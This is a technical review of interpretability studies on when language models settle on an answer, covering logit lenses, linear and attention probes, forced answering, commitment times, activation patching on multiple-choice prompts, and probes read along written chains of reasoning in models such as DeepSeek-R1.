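When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The readout was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and switched to the next token in the last few. The basic method works only for words that are a single token.

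Including later words creates a new ambiguity when reading an answer. In the example about Australia's capital, a high score for "Sydney" could mean that the model will answer Sydney, or that it will soon mention Sydney and reject it.

The output layer applied after J can also affect the result. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B to its later versions. At 30 positions just before a carried digit in written additions, the token that came next had a median rank of 49,591 with the final version's own output layer and 2 with the base version's. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so a poor rank may reflect a mismatched readout rather than missing information.

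### Information the output does not express

The output layer can fail to express information even when it is present in the last hidden state. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Learning to Read Out* with Pythia, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should score "are" above "is". Which word it scores higher depends only on the component of the normalised last state along u_are − u_is, whereas a linear probe can use any direction to distinguish singular from plural subjects.

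At training step 512, about 0.4% of the way through, the probe was almost perfect on Pythia-6.9B, while the model's own choice of verb was at chance. Unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same states. Probes trained on the prompt tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so neither the surface words nor the fitting procedure explains the probe's accuracy. The states separated singular from plural subjects, but not along the direction that determines the model's choice between the two verbs.

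Using an unembedding matrix from a different checkpoint helped in another case, though the gain is hard to interpret. When Pythia-1B states from step 1,000 were decoded with the matrix from the same step, the right verb was chosen 80.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the final matrix. But when He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on the final matrix's orientation relative to the early states.

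He and colleagues also trained small models of 31 million weights, varying how fast the unembedding matrix learned. They compared how well a probe predicted how common the next word is with how well the model itself did. Early in training, the gap between the two was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. It closed by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal learning rate, and by step 1,024 in the other runs. Final losses were nearly the same. Each condition had only one run.

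In later Pythia checkpoints, the model's own choices become as accurate as the probe on several tasks, so the large gap at step 512 can't be used to estimate how much a fully trained model leaves unexpressed. The gap does show that the hidden state can contain an answer even when the output layer shows no preference.

### Demanding an answer partway through

Researchers can track a model's current answer through a chain of thought by repeating forced answering at many points. They cut the chain off at each point, add a cue such as "Final answer:", and record either the answer the model writes or the probability it gives each option. Boppana and colleagues used this method alongside trained probes on large reasoning models.

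With greedy decoding (temperature zero), letting the model continue without a cue can't show whether it had already computed its answer. If a researcher restarts the model partway through its own greedy output, it writes the same remaining text and reaches the same answer. This happens even when the restart comes after the first word and the answer depends entirely on a calculation in the last line.

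Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure probabilities instead. For a yes-no question, they calculate after each token

δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

P(yes) is the probability that the model continues with a specified way of writing "yes", or the sum of the probabilities if there are several ways. The probability of a continuation longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the main experiments, the continuations are final lines such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". The probability of the shared word "Verdict:" cancels, so δ is the log-odds that forced answering would give after that cue. As before, a δ of 2 corresponds to 88% for "yes".

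Zhang and colleagues define the commitment time as the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ keeps the same sign until the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the answer. Suppose the values of δ after each of the first eight tokens are −3, 1, 2.5, −0.5, 1.2, 2.4, 3 and 6, and the ninth token is "yes". The third value is large enough, but the sign changes at the fourth. The fifth is below 2, so commitment comes at the sixth token and the lead is 3.

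Researchers can apply this definition only once they know the whole answer, and it covers only the chosen answer words. With more than two options, they would need another rule, such as a minimum margin over the runner-up.

### How early the preference becomes stable

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, with greedy decoding on 352 short arithmetic problems. Most were about whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and then a verdict. Other conditions changed the prompt wording, replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", or changed the question to whether one sum was greater than another. A second run used stricter templates so that a program could recognise every answer.

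| Condition | Problems | Answer at token (mean) | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original parity task | 96 | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| New prompt wording | 96 | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| New answer words | 96 | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of sums | 64 | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The average lead was positive in every condition, and it stayed positive when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 2 to 8. Three other models also showed positive leads. But the length of the lead clearly depends on the template, and the parity template makes it look more impressive than it is. The word "even" or "odd" already appears in that template's fourth line, but the lead is measured up to the verdict in the fifth. With the threshold at 8, the parity leads are roughly as long as the text between that word and the verdict, so a human reader may have known the answer just as early.

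In the main run, a minority of long leads raised the average. The median lead in the original parity task was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the written total to the verdict. This is consistent with the preference becoming stable once the model has written the total.

The comparison task gives better evidence of an early preference. Among correct answers, the median lead was 36 tokens, so δ was usually stable from almost the first token, before the model had written any sum. One can often guess from the sizes of the numbers which sum is greater, but not whether a total is even.

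An early preference can also be wrong, since δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Ten of the 64 comparison answers were incorrect, and in eight of these δ had stabilised on the wrong answer, on average 18.6 tokens ahead. In these runs, the sign of δ changed 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7 times for correct answers, and the final margin was less than half as large.

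Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment while the model was still writing. Their rule stopped when the absolute value of δ was at least 2 and its last three available signs agreed. On the parity tasks, it usually stopped near the first token, when the model strongly preferred one answer but had not yet calculated anything. The rule matched the eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparison task, it was right 95% of the time.

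Rules tuned on other runs did much better in the stricter experiment, matching 90% to 100% of eventual answers. But on the parity tasks, they made no prediction until at least 65% to 75% of the response was complete. A large δ at one moment therefore indicates a strong current preference, but later values are needed to tell whether that preference lasts.

### Reading the score from hidden states

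δ also gives a probe a more precise target than a yes-no label. Zhang and colleagues predicted it with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, from the latest token's hidden state at layer 21 of 36. On unseen problems in the same condition, predicted and actual scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. One readout trained on all three parity conditions together did about as well.

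The readout transferred poorly to a prompt wording missing from its training data. The correlation fell to 0.44, or 0.38 when the readout used states from several layers. The readout transferred better to new answer words, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.70. Matching the average and scale of the states did not fix the poor transfer to the new wording. A readout has enough weights to use partly different entries for each wording, so it could do well on the pooled data even if the wordings did not all share one direction.

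The hidden state also encodes how far the model has got in the template, and δ tends to grow towards the end. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to split each state into eight numbers for the preference and eight for the position. In the pooled tests, the preference numbers predicted δ with correlations of 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.40 to 0.72 for the position numbers. Position alone therefore does not explain the readout, but the network did not fully separate it from preference.

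The fitted direction was an excellent readout of the model's preference, but changing the state along it had little effect on that preference, at least with the intervention tested. At the highest strength tested at layer 24, δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, by 0.12 on average, while the average distance to a tie was about 2.6. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of cases. In a small follow-up test, none of the answers the model went on to write changed.

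The choice of answer words affects the score itself. In the stricter run, Zhang and colleagues computed δ from full final lines and from the bare answer words. The two versions had correlations of at least 0.99, but after the change in prompt wording they favoured different answers in 11% of the sampled states. Most of these cases were presumably close to a tie, and any commitment time reported for them depends partly on the choice of wording.

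### When probes and answers diverge

Dalton combined probes with forced answering on written addition. The study followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton used linear probes to look for the carries and the digits of the result.

At the end of the prompt, carry probes were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for always guessing the more common value. Digit probes reached only 23%, below the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. Yet the model could often give the correct sum at that point. In a separate test on 100 shorter problems, the fine-tuned version answered 99% correctly without any reasoning. This is the opposite of the Pythia result, since here the model could produce an answer that the probe could not find. The model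 could keep calculating through later layers and answer tokens, while each probe read a single state and was trained on at most 192 problems.

Dalton then gave the fine-tuned version two-thirds of its own reasoning on those 100 problems and forced it to answer. Accuracy fell from 99% to 19%, then rose to 89% with the complete reasoning. For the version after reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 98% to 17%, then rose to 95%. On longer additions, accuracy also followed a U shape over the course of the reasoning.

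The model may still have had the answer in between. After a half-finished column calculation, partial results are likely continuations, so the model may respond to the cue with one of them. Forced answering measures what the model would output after a particular text and cue, which can differ from what it could still compute.

Dalton also measured when the forced answer became correct and stayed correct at every later test point. In every pairing of the version that wrote the reasoning with the version that answered, at most 19% of cases had reached this point halfway through the reasoning. By the end, 40% to 84% had, depending on the pairing. This standard is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' in one respect, because a model that settles on a wrong answer never counts as committed.

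Dalton concludes that a probe can decode information from a model's hidden states without the model being committed to it, since the carry probes performed similarly across training stages while the answers changed greatly during the reasoning. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the carry probes had also fallen to 57–61%, close to the baseline, two-thirds of the way through, and a carry is only one ingredient of the answer. Attempts to change the carry inside the model did not reliably work, and moving states along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving them along random directions.

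The written reasoning had a much clearer effect. On ten problems, the fine-tuned version had reached a wrong sum when it wrote out its reasoning, although both it and the final version answered correctly from the prompt alone. When Dalton supplied the faulty reasoning to both, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems and the final version on seven.

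## Trained probes on the prompt: multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for finding where in a prompt an answer forms. The candidate answers are already in the prompt, each on its own line, so researchers can compare the hidden states after each option, after the whole list and at the last token before the reply. If the prompt requires an immediate one-letter reply, the model writes nothing beforehand that could change its answer. The format also adds a step, because a model that has identified the right text must still find the letter that labels it.

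Smaller models can fail at that step alone. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right when it had to name the letter, which is about the level of guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the texts of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68% right by letter and 65% by text.

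In the larger model, Lieberum and colleagues traced the choice of letter to a small part of the network. Each attention step has many heads that run in parallel, each drawing on earlier tokens in its own pattern. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the right option to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then attend from the last token to the matching letter and raise its logit. They seem to find the letter partly through a feature for "Nth item in a list". A three-dimensional approximation of this feature worked as well as the full vectors when the options were labelled A to D, but it recovered only a third to a half of the effect when the labels were random capitals.

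Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers that determine the answer by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They ran the same question with the right option in two different positions and copied the last token's state between the runs. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 changed the answer, mostly through a single attention head. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed probability going first to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and then switching to the letters in the prompt at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 its symbol. But they patched only the last token, so their experiments could not show whether the model had singled out an option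 earlier in the prompt.

### A score after every option

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied those earlier tokens. They used two open, instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B with 28 layers and Qwen3-8B with 36. Most of their questions came from ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, 2,365 of which had four options. They also adapted a colour-copying task from Wiegreffe and colleagues, with 100 questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" Each prompt contains the question, then four options, each on its own line after a letter in brackets. It ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

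The first probe reads the hidden state at the line break after each option. At that point, the model has processed the option's text but none of the options below it, so any judgement after option A can rest only on the question and that option. Wong and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to tell the right option from the three wrong ones. They trained it on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and kept all four options of a question on the same side of the split.

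They measured the probe's AUC over all options and how often it gave the right option the highest score within its question. Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer.

The direction fitted on science questions also worked on the colour task without further training. From layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, it ranked the right colour first in every question. The colours are trivial to separate because only the right one appears in the question, so the transfer from science questions is more informative than the separation itself. But the direction may partly measure how closely an option matches the wording above it, and a repeated colour matches perfectly. Wong and colleagues trained on ARC-Easy to make such overlap less useful, though science questions and their answers also share vocabulary.

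### Position first, letter later

To identify the winning option rather than only score each one, Wong and colleagues trained a second probe with four outputs, one per option, on the states at the end of the list and at the tokens of "Answer: (". In the middle layers, this probe could identify the winner at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". Its accuracy there did not keep rising with depth. At the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose steeply.

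The four outputs have an ambiguous meaning. In every training prompt the first option is A, so a probe that answers "A" may have found the first place in the list or the letter A. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the texts in their order and applied the same probe without retraining it. A shuffled version of the colour question could look like this:

| Place in the list | Letter | Text |
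|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | white (right) |
| 2 | A | grey |
| 3 | D | black |
| 4 | B | brown |

A probe that reads positions will choose its first output, which it learned under the name A. A probe that reads letters will choose C. Scoring every prediction against both targets gave opposite results at the two ends of the prompt:

| Hidden state | Accuracy for the letter | Accuracy for the position |
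|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | Collapses | Stays high |
| Answer prefix, late layers | Approaches the maximum | Collapses |

If every order of the letters is equally likely, the correct answer text keeps its usual letter in a quarter of the prompts. The letter accuracy of a probe that reads positions perfectly would therefore collapse to 25%, not to zero.

At the end of the list, the probe can identify the position of the winning option, but not the answer the model will print. An ordinary accuracy curve would not have shown this difference. Without the shuffled prompts, the early and late readouts would both have looked like the answer "A".

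Using patching, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Suppose the correct option is third in one prompt and first in another, and the two prompts use different letters. They copy part of a hidden state from the second prompt into the first. If that part holds the position, the model should output the letter of the first option in the first prompt. If it holds the letter, the model should output the correct letter from the second prompt, regardless of that letter's position.

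They trained a 16-dimensional subspace to carry the position and tested it on other prompts. On colour questions, the output matched the prediction in 93% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 91% for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer. On ARC-Easy, it matched in 88% and 84% of cases, respectively. These figures average over pairs of prompts that differ in position, in letters or in both, and include only questions the model answers correctly.

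In Gemma, the position could be changed in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token. The result at the letter needs careful interpretation because the letter comes before its answer text. The state there can encode the letter's place in the list but not whether the answer is correct.

### Replacing one coordinate

Wong and colleagues also patched their own models, to test whether the signals their probes found affect the output. They started from two prompts with different answers, called clean and corrupted. They ran the corrupted prompt, replaced part of a hidden state with its value from the clean run, and measured how far the clean answer recovered:

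faithfulness = (logit_patched − logit_corrupted) / (logit_clean − logit_corrupted)

All three logits are for the letter that answers the clean prompt. If this logit is 12 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 10 after patching, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the logit further from its clean-run value.

For the per-option probe, they changed only the component along the probe's direction, w, scaled to length 1:

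h_patched = h_corrupted + (w · h_clean − w · h_corrupted) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), a corrupted state of (1, 2) has a score of 2.2 along w, and a clean state of (3, 4) has a score of 5. The patch adds 2.8 times w to the corrupted state, producing (2.68, 4.24), which also has a score of 5. The part of the corrupted state at right angles to w doesn't change. No smaller change to the state would give it the clean score.

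There are two ways to decide which line break receives which score. Let the clean prompt list "(A) white" and "(B) grey", with white as the right answer. One kind of corrupted prompt swaps the letters, so that it lists "(B) white" and "(A) grey". Content-aligned patching copies the score from white to white and from grey to grey. Symbol-aligned patching copies it from A to A and from B to B, so grey receives the score that white had. A second kind of corrupted prompt leaves the letters in place and swaps the texts. The table gives the faithfulness for both kinds, along with the results of replacing the entire state:

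| What the patch copies | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, content-aligned | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| One coordinate, symbol-aligned | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Whole state, content-aligned | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Whole state, symbol-aligned | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

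Wong and colleagues read the contrast between 0.870 and −0.01 as a sign that the coordinate is tied to the letter. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe learned to separate right options from wrong ones. White is right in both prompts, so content-aligned patching replaces one high score with another and should change almost nothing. Symbol-aligned patching raises the score of grey and lowers that of white. If later layers use the score, the model should now answer as if grey were right, and grey's letter is A, the clean answer. The same reasoning predicts a low and a high value when the texts move.

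On this reading, the experiment provides little evidence about letters, but it shows that the score affects the answer. Changing one number at each of two line breaks recovered 87% of the difference in Llama. The effect in Qwen was about half as large, so more of the relevant information there may lie outside w.

When only the letters differ between the prompts, copying the full line-break states from white to white and from grey to grey completely restored the clean answer in Llama. The option texts and their correctness are the same in both runs, so the states must also carry the letters. Each option's letter is therefore available at its own line break early on, but according to the four-way probe, the winning option's letter appears only near the output.

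With the texts swapped, copying the whole state by letter scored only 0.178 in Llama, compared with 0.747 for copying a single coordinate. Wong and colleagues suspect that the new state conflicts with its surroundings, because it describes white and the tokens just before it describe grey. The same replacement worked well in Qwen.

### A readable winner without control

The four-way probe has four weight vectors, one per output, and these span a subspace. Wong and colleagues replaced the component of the hidden state inside this subspace and left the rest alone:

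h_patched = h_corrupted + P (h_clean − h_corrupted)

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ. The four weight vectors of a penalized probe of this type sum to zero, so they span three dimensions rather than four.

Patching this subspace had a negligible effect on the output at the line break after the last option and at the word "Answer". At the opening bracket, the last token before the reply, faithfulness rose steeply to above 1, so the clean letter had a higher logit than in the clean run.

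The strong effect at the bracket is not very surprising, because the model computes its letter there, and a late-layer subspace that separates the letters must lie close to the directions that the unembedding uses. The lack of an effect at the end of the list is more interesting, but only the corrupted prompts that move the texts really test it. In those prompts the right option changes position, and patching still did almost nothing, even though the probe could read the position from the state there. Moving the letters leaves the right option in place, so the two states encode the same position and patching has nothing to correct.

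So the winner could be read at a token where patching this subspace did not change the answer. The model may still use the signal, because it can recompute the winner at later tokens from the four options, which the patch left untouched, and this may undo the patch's effect. The subspace may also leave out dimensions that affect the answer. Wong and colleagues warn against comparing their two interventions too closely, because one changes a single dimension and the other several, but the one that changes several had the weaker effect.

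Evidence from other models suggests that the last token attends to the individual options. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) studied 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found heads in the middle layers that attend from the last token to the options' line breaks. They scored each option within a single head by the dot product of the last token's query vector and the key vector at the option's line break, taken before the model adds position information.

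They chose the best head using 5% of the questions, then answered the rest by picking the option with the highest score. This beat the model's own answers by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Setting the output of such heads to zero brought accuracy close to chance. If Llama and Qwen work the same way, the model uses the scores at the individual line breaks, and the summary at the end of the list may be a by-product that it hardly uses.

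### The correct option or the chosen one

Wong and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their probes predict the correct option or the model's own choice. They define the label of the per-option probe as the correct option, but then describe it as the option the model will select, and at one point they equate the correct option with the model's output. Similarly, they introduce the four-way probe as a predictor of the letter the model prints, but later say they label each prompt with the correct option.

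The two possible labels, the correct answer and the model's own answer, usually coincide on ARC-Easy. Mueller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and 79% for Gemma 2 2B, so for models of this size the labels probably differ on about 7% to 21% of questions. Changing the labels would hardly affect the layers and tokens at which the probes succeed, but it would change the conclusion. Probes trained on correct answers show that after the options the model has information about which one is right, but they don't show which one it will give as its answer. This problem affects the patching results less, because patching measures the model's own logits.

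Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a separate probe for each label, at the last token of the prompt. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice can matter:

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the probe for correct answers | How often this probe and the model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 85.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% |
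| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 59.2% |

On the science questions, labeling the data with the correct answer instead of the model's own choice would make little difference. On the other two sets, a probe for the correct answer would be wrong about the model's reply about 40% of the time. Probes for the model's choice often exceeded 90% accuracy, so the hidden state contained that choice as well. In Llama on TruthfulQA, the correct answer became readable in earlier layers than the model's choice, which appeared more abruptly.

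Part of the gap may come from the datasets. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, but Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases. A probe trained on the correct answers can learn to choose this option more often, but Llama wasn't trained on those labels. The probe's 89.1% is therefore not purely a measure of what Llama had computed.

Park and colleagues also compared the subspaces of the two probes on three sets of questions with large gaps. The average angle between the subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 in the later layers, about what random subspaces would give. Directions used to read hidden states can point far apart even when they pick up related signals. The states projected onto the two subspaces were still moderately similar, scoring 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where random subspaces reached at most about 0.2. The two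 answers therefore overlap in the hidden state, but a single direction fitted to one could predict the other poorly.

### When the question comes last

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two fairly small models and one prompt template, and that they did not examine known biases, such as a preference for certain positions or for longer options. They also expect that a model may work differently when it has to explain its answer or reason before giving it. For instance, Han and colleagues could barely read a 7B reasoning model's final answer letter early in its reasoning.

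The order of the prompt also affects when a model evaluates the options. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists of items with a request such as to find the fruit. When the request came first, the model marked each item as a match or not while processing it. They showed this by replacing one item's states with those from a run in which it matched the request, and all other items' states with those from runs in which they did not. At the end of the prompt, they also inserted early-layer or middle-layer states from a run with yet another request. The model then chose the item marked as a match, although it fitted neither the request in the prompt nor the inserted one.

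This supports the simpler reading of the per-option scores in a much larger model. The marks were on the individual items, and moving a mark changed the answer accordingly.

When the list came before the request, planting a mark had little effect. The model instead compared the items with the request at the end of the prompt, using a small set of attention heads. When Sharma and colleagues disabled 79 of these heads, fewer than 2% of the total, accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%. Disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. In this order, the model processes the line breaks before it sees the request, so a probe on them cannot identify the item that answers it.

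## Trained probes along a written chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a probe can track its emerging answer through the text only if the probe works across different wordings and lengths of reasoning.

### Arithmetic in a fixed format

Kudo and colleagues removed most of that variation. A typical problem reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt lead the model to restate the equations and then solve C, B and A in turn. All problems at one difficulty level share one format, so a given token position always plays the same role. The researchers could therefore train a separate probe for each position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Each probe chooses among the ten digits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes reached these accuracies:

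| Value | Calculation steps needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

Only C was reliably readable before the model began to write. At a 90% accuracy threshold, B became readable in the equation "B = 2 + 3", just before the model wrote "B = 5", and A became readable in "A = 1 + B", two equations before "A = 6".

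The order of the equations does not explain this pattern, because in two-step problems the value that needs one step was readable before the reasoning whether its equation came first or second. Across nine models, probes for this value reached at least 86% at that point, compared with 40% to 73% for the two-step answer. The two-step figures are hard to interpret because the probes may compute part of the addition themselves and some digits are more common as results than others.

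Some problems included an equation that the answer did not depend on. Probes could read its result with 99.1% accuracy before the written reasoning began, so the model had evidently calculated it anyway. During the reasoning, accuracy was only 34.5%.

To test whether the early results affect the answer, Kudo and colleagues patched hidden states from a problem with "B = 2 + 3" into one with "B = 2 + 4". Replacing the states from layer 12 upwards at the two tokens where B was readable changed the answer to match the other problem in all 2,000 cases. Replacing the states at the next three tokens never did. But the two tokens probably include the changed number, so the patch may have altered the number that the model copied into its reasoning rather than a sum it had already worked out.

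They then repeated the patch but made the model continue from the original written reasoning, and the answer followed that reasoning in all 2,000 cases. The patched states therefore affected the answer only by changing what the model wrote.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without a written chain of reasoning. The models were small 12-layer transformers, trained from scratch to answer questions about made-up facts, for example which of three people has the highest value of some attribute. One version answered directly, while the other first wrote down the three values. In the direct version, a linear probe could not recover the answer from the early layers, and its accuracy rose gradually towards the output. In the version that wrote the values, accuracy was high at every layer, because little computation remained once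 the values were in the text. Probe accuracy at each layer therefore depends on what the model has already written, and an answer that is readable in an early layer may simply be easy to work out from the preceding text.

### Three readouts of the same reasoning

Large reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens without following a template, going back over earlier steps and comparing options in no fixed order. Boppana and colleagues studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Both models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

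The researchers used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer at many points in each reasoning text. The first, forced answering, cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer with a letter. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the reasoning seemed to favour. The researchers instructed it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. The third was an attention probe trained on the hidden states of one layer.

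An attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns which of them to rely on. In its simplest form, it has one vector q that scores the tokens and one vector w for each answer option:

α(j) = exp(q · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(k)), summed over all tokens k so far

score of an option = w · Σ α(j) h(j), summed over all tokens j so far

The weights α add up to 1, so the probe forms a weighted average of the hidden states and applies a linear classifier to it. The difference between the scores of options A and B still depends on a single direction, w_A − w_B. But the weights depend on the hidden states, so the probe as a whole is not linear.

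Suppose three tokens have the values 0.2, 4 and −0.1 along w_A − w_B, and q gives them scores of 0, 3 and 0. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the weighted average is 3.64. If A and B are the only options, the probe gives A a probability of 97%. A probe that read only the last token would give A slightly under 50%, even though the second token clearly favors A.

Boppana and colleagues cut the reasoning off at random points and trained the probe to predict the eventual answer from the text before the cut. If they had used only complete texts, the probe could have learned to look for the closing sentences, where the model usually states its answer. They trained one probe per layer on MMLU questions and reported the best layer. In DeepSeek-R1, the answer was readable from about layer 20 onwards.

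### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the eventual answer well from the very start of the reasoning, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved gradually. To put a number on this difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes:

| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and monitor | Slope gap, forced answering and monitor |
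|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole text and the monitor's from 40% to 92%, the slopes would be 0.10 and 0.52, and the gap 0.42. A gap near zero means that both improve at about the same rate, but one may still be more accurate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would have a gap of zero.

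Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a large gap "performative", meaning that the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. For example, one MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

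On MMLU, the model usually gives the same answer as the probe when forced to answer early, so the early signal does not depend on the probe alone. The comparison with the monitor is weaker evidence that something is missing from the text, because the monitor had to ignore its own knowledge and wait for explicit signs of a preference. A reader who solved the question could often have predicted the answer before seeing any reasoning, since strong models get most MMLU questions right. The gap between the probe and the monitor therefore measures how late a preference becomes explicit in the text, and a more cautious monitor would produce a larger gap.

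The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU. Some information about the answer is present early even on hard questions. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the probe or forced answering matched the eventual answer in about 60% of cases.

Smaller models gave a similar picture on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues tested four models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over the whole text, the best probe's accuracy rose with size:

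| Model | Probe accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.4% |
| 7B | 64.5% |
| 14B | 71.8% |
| 32B | 73.4% |
| 671B (DeepSeek-R1) | 88.0% |

For the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the pattern for difficulty, because a smaller model finds the same question harder and has to do more of the work in its written reasoning. The exact differences between sizes are uncertain, however, because the probes for the 14B and 32B models failed at many layers, possibly due to unstable training. The researchers left out GPQA-Diamond because the smaller models tended to answer with the same few letters.

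### Hedging and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark three kinds of turning point in the text: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU texts, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These texts had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

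They conclude that turning points mostly reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports a connection between the two, but the rate falls only by about half. Even when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, DeepSeek-R1 changed course in its written reasoning about once every 50 steps.

If turning points reflect changes in the model's preference, the two should occur close together. The researchers checked whether turning points appeared within ten steps after a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU texts, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS showed yet another pattern. The results also varied with the window and the threshold, so the researchers found no consistent local link.

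In one example, the model was asked what a "print" statement outputs in Python 3. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

### Why one direction fails at arbitrary tokens

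Boppana and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe, which sees only one token's hidden state. They trained and tested it on tokens from anywhere in the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU texts, it reached 31.9%, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, about chance. The linear probe was slightly better than chance only in the later layers and near the end of the text.

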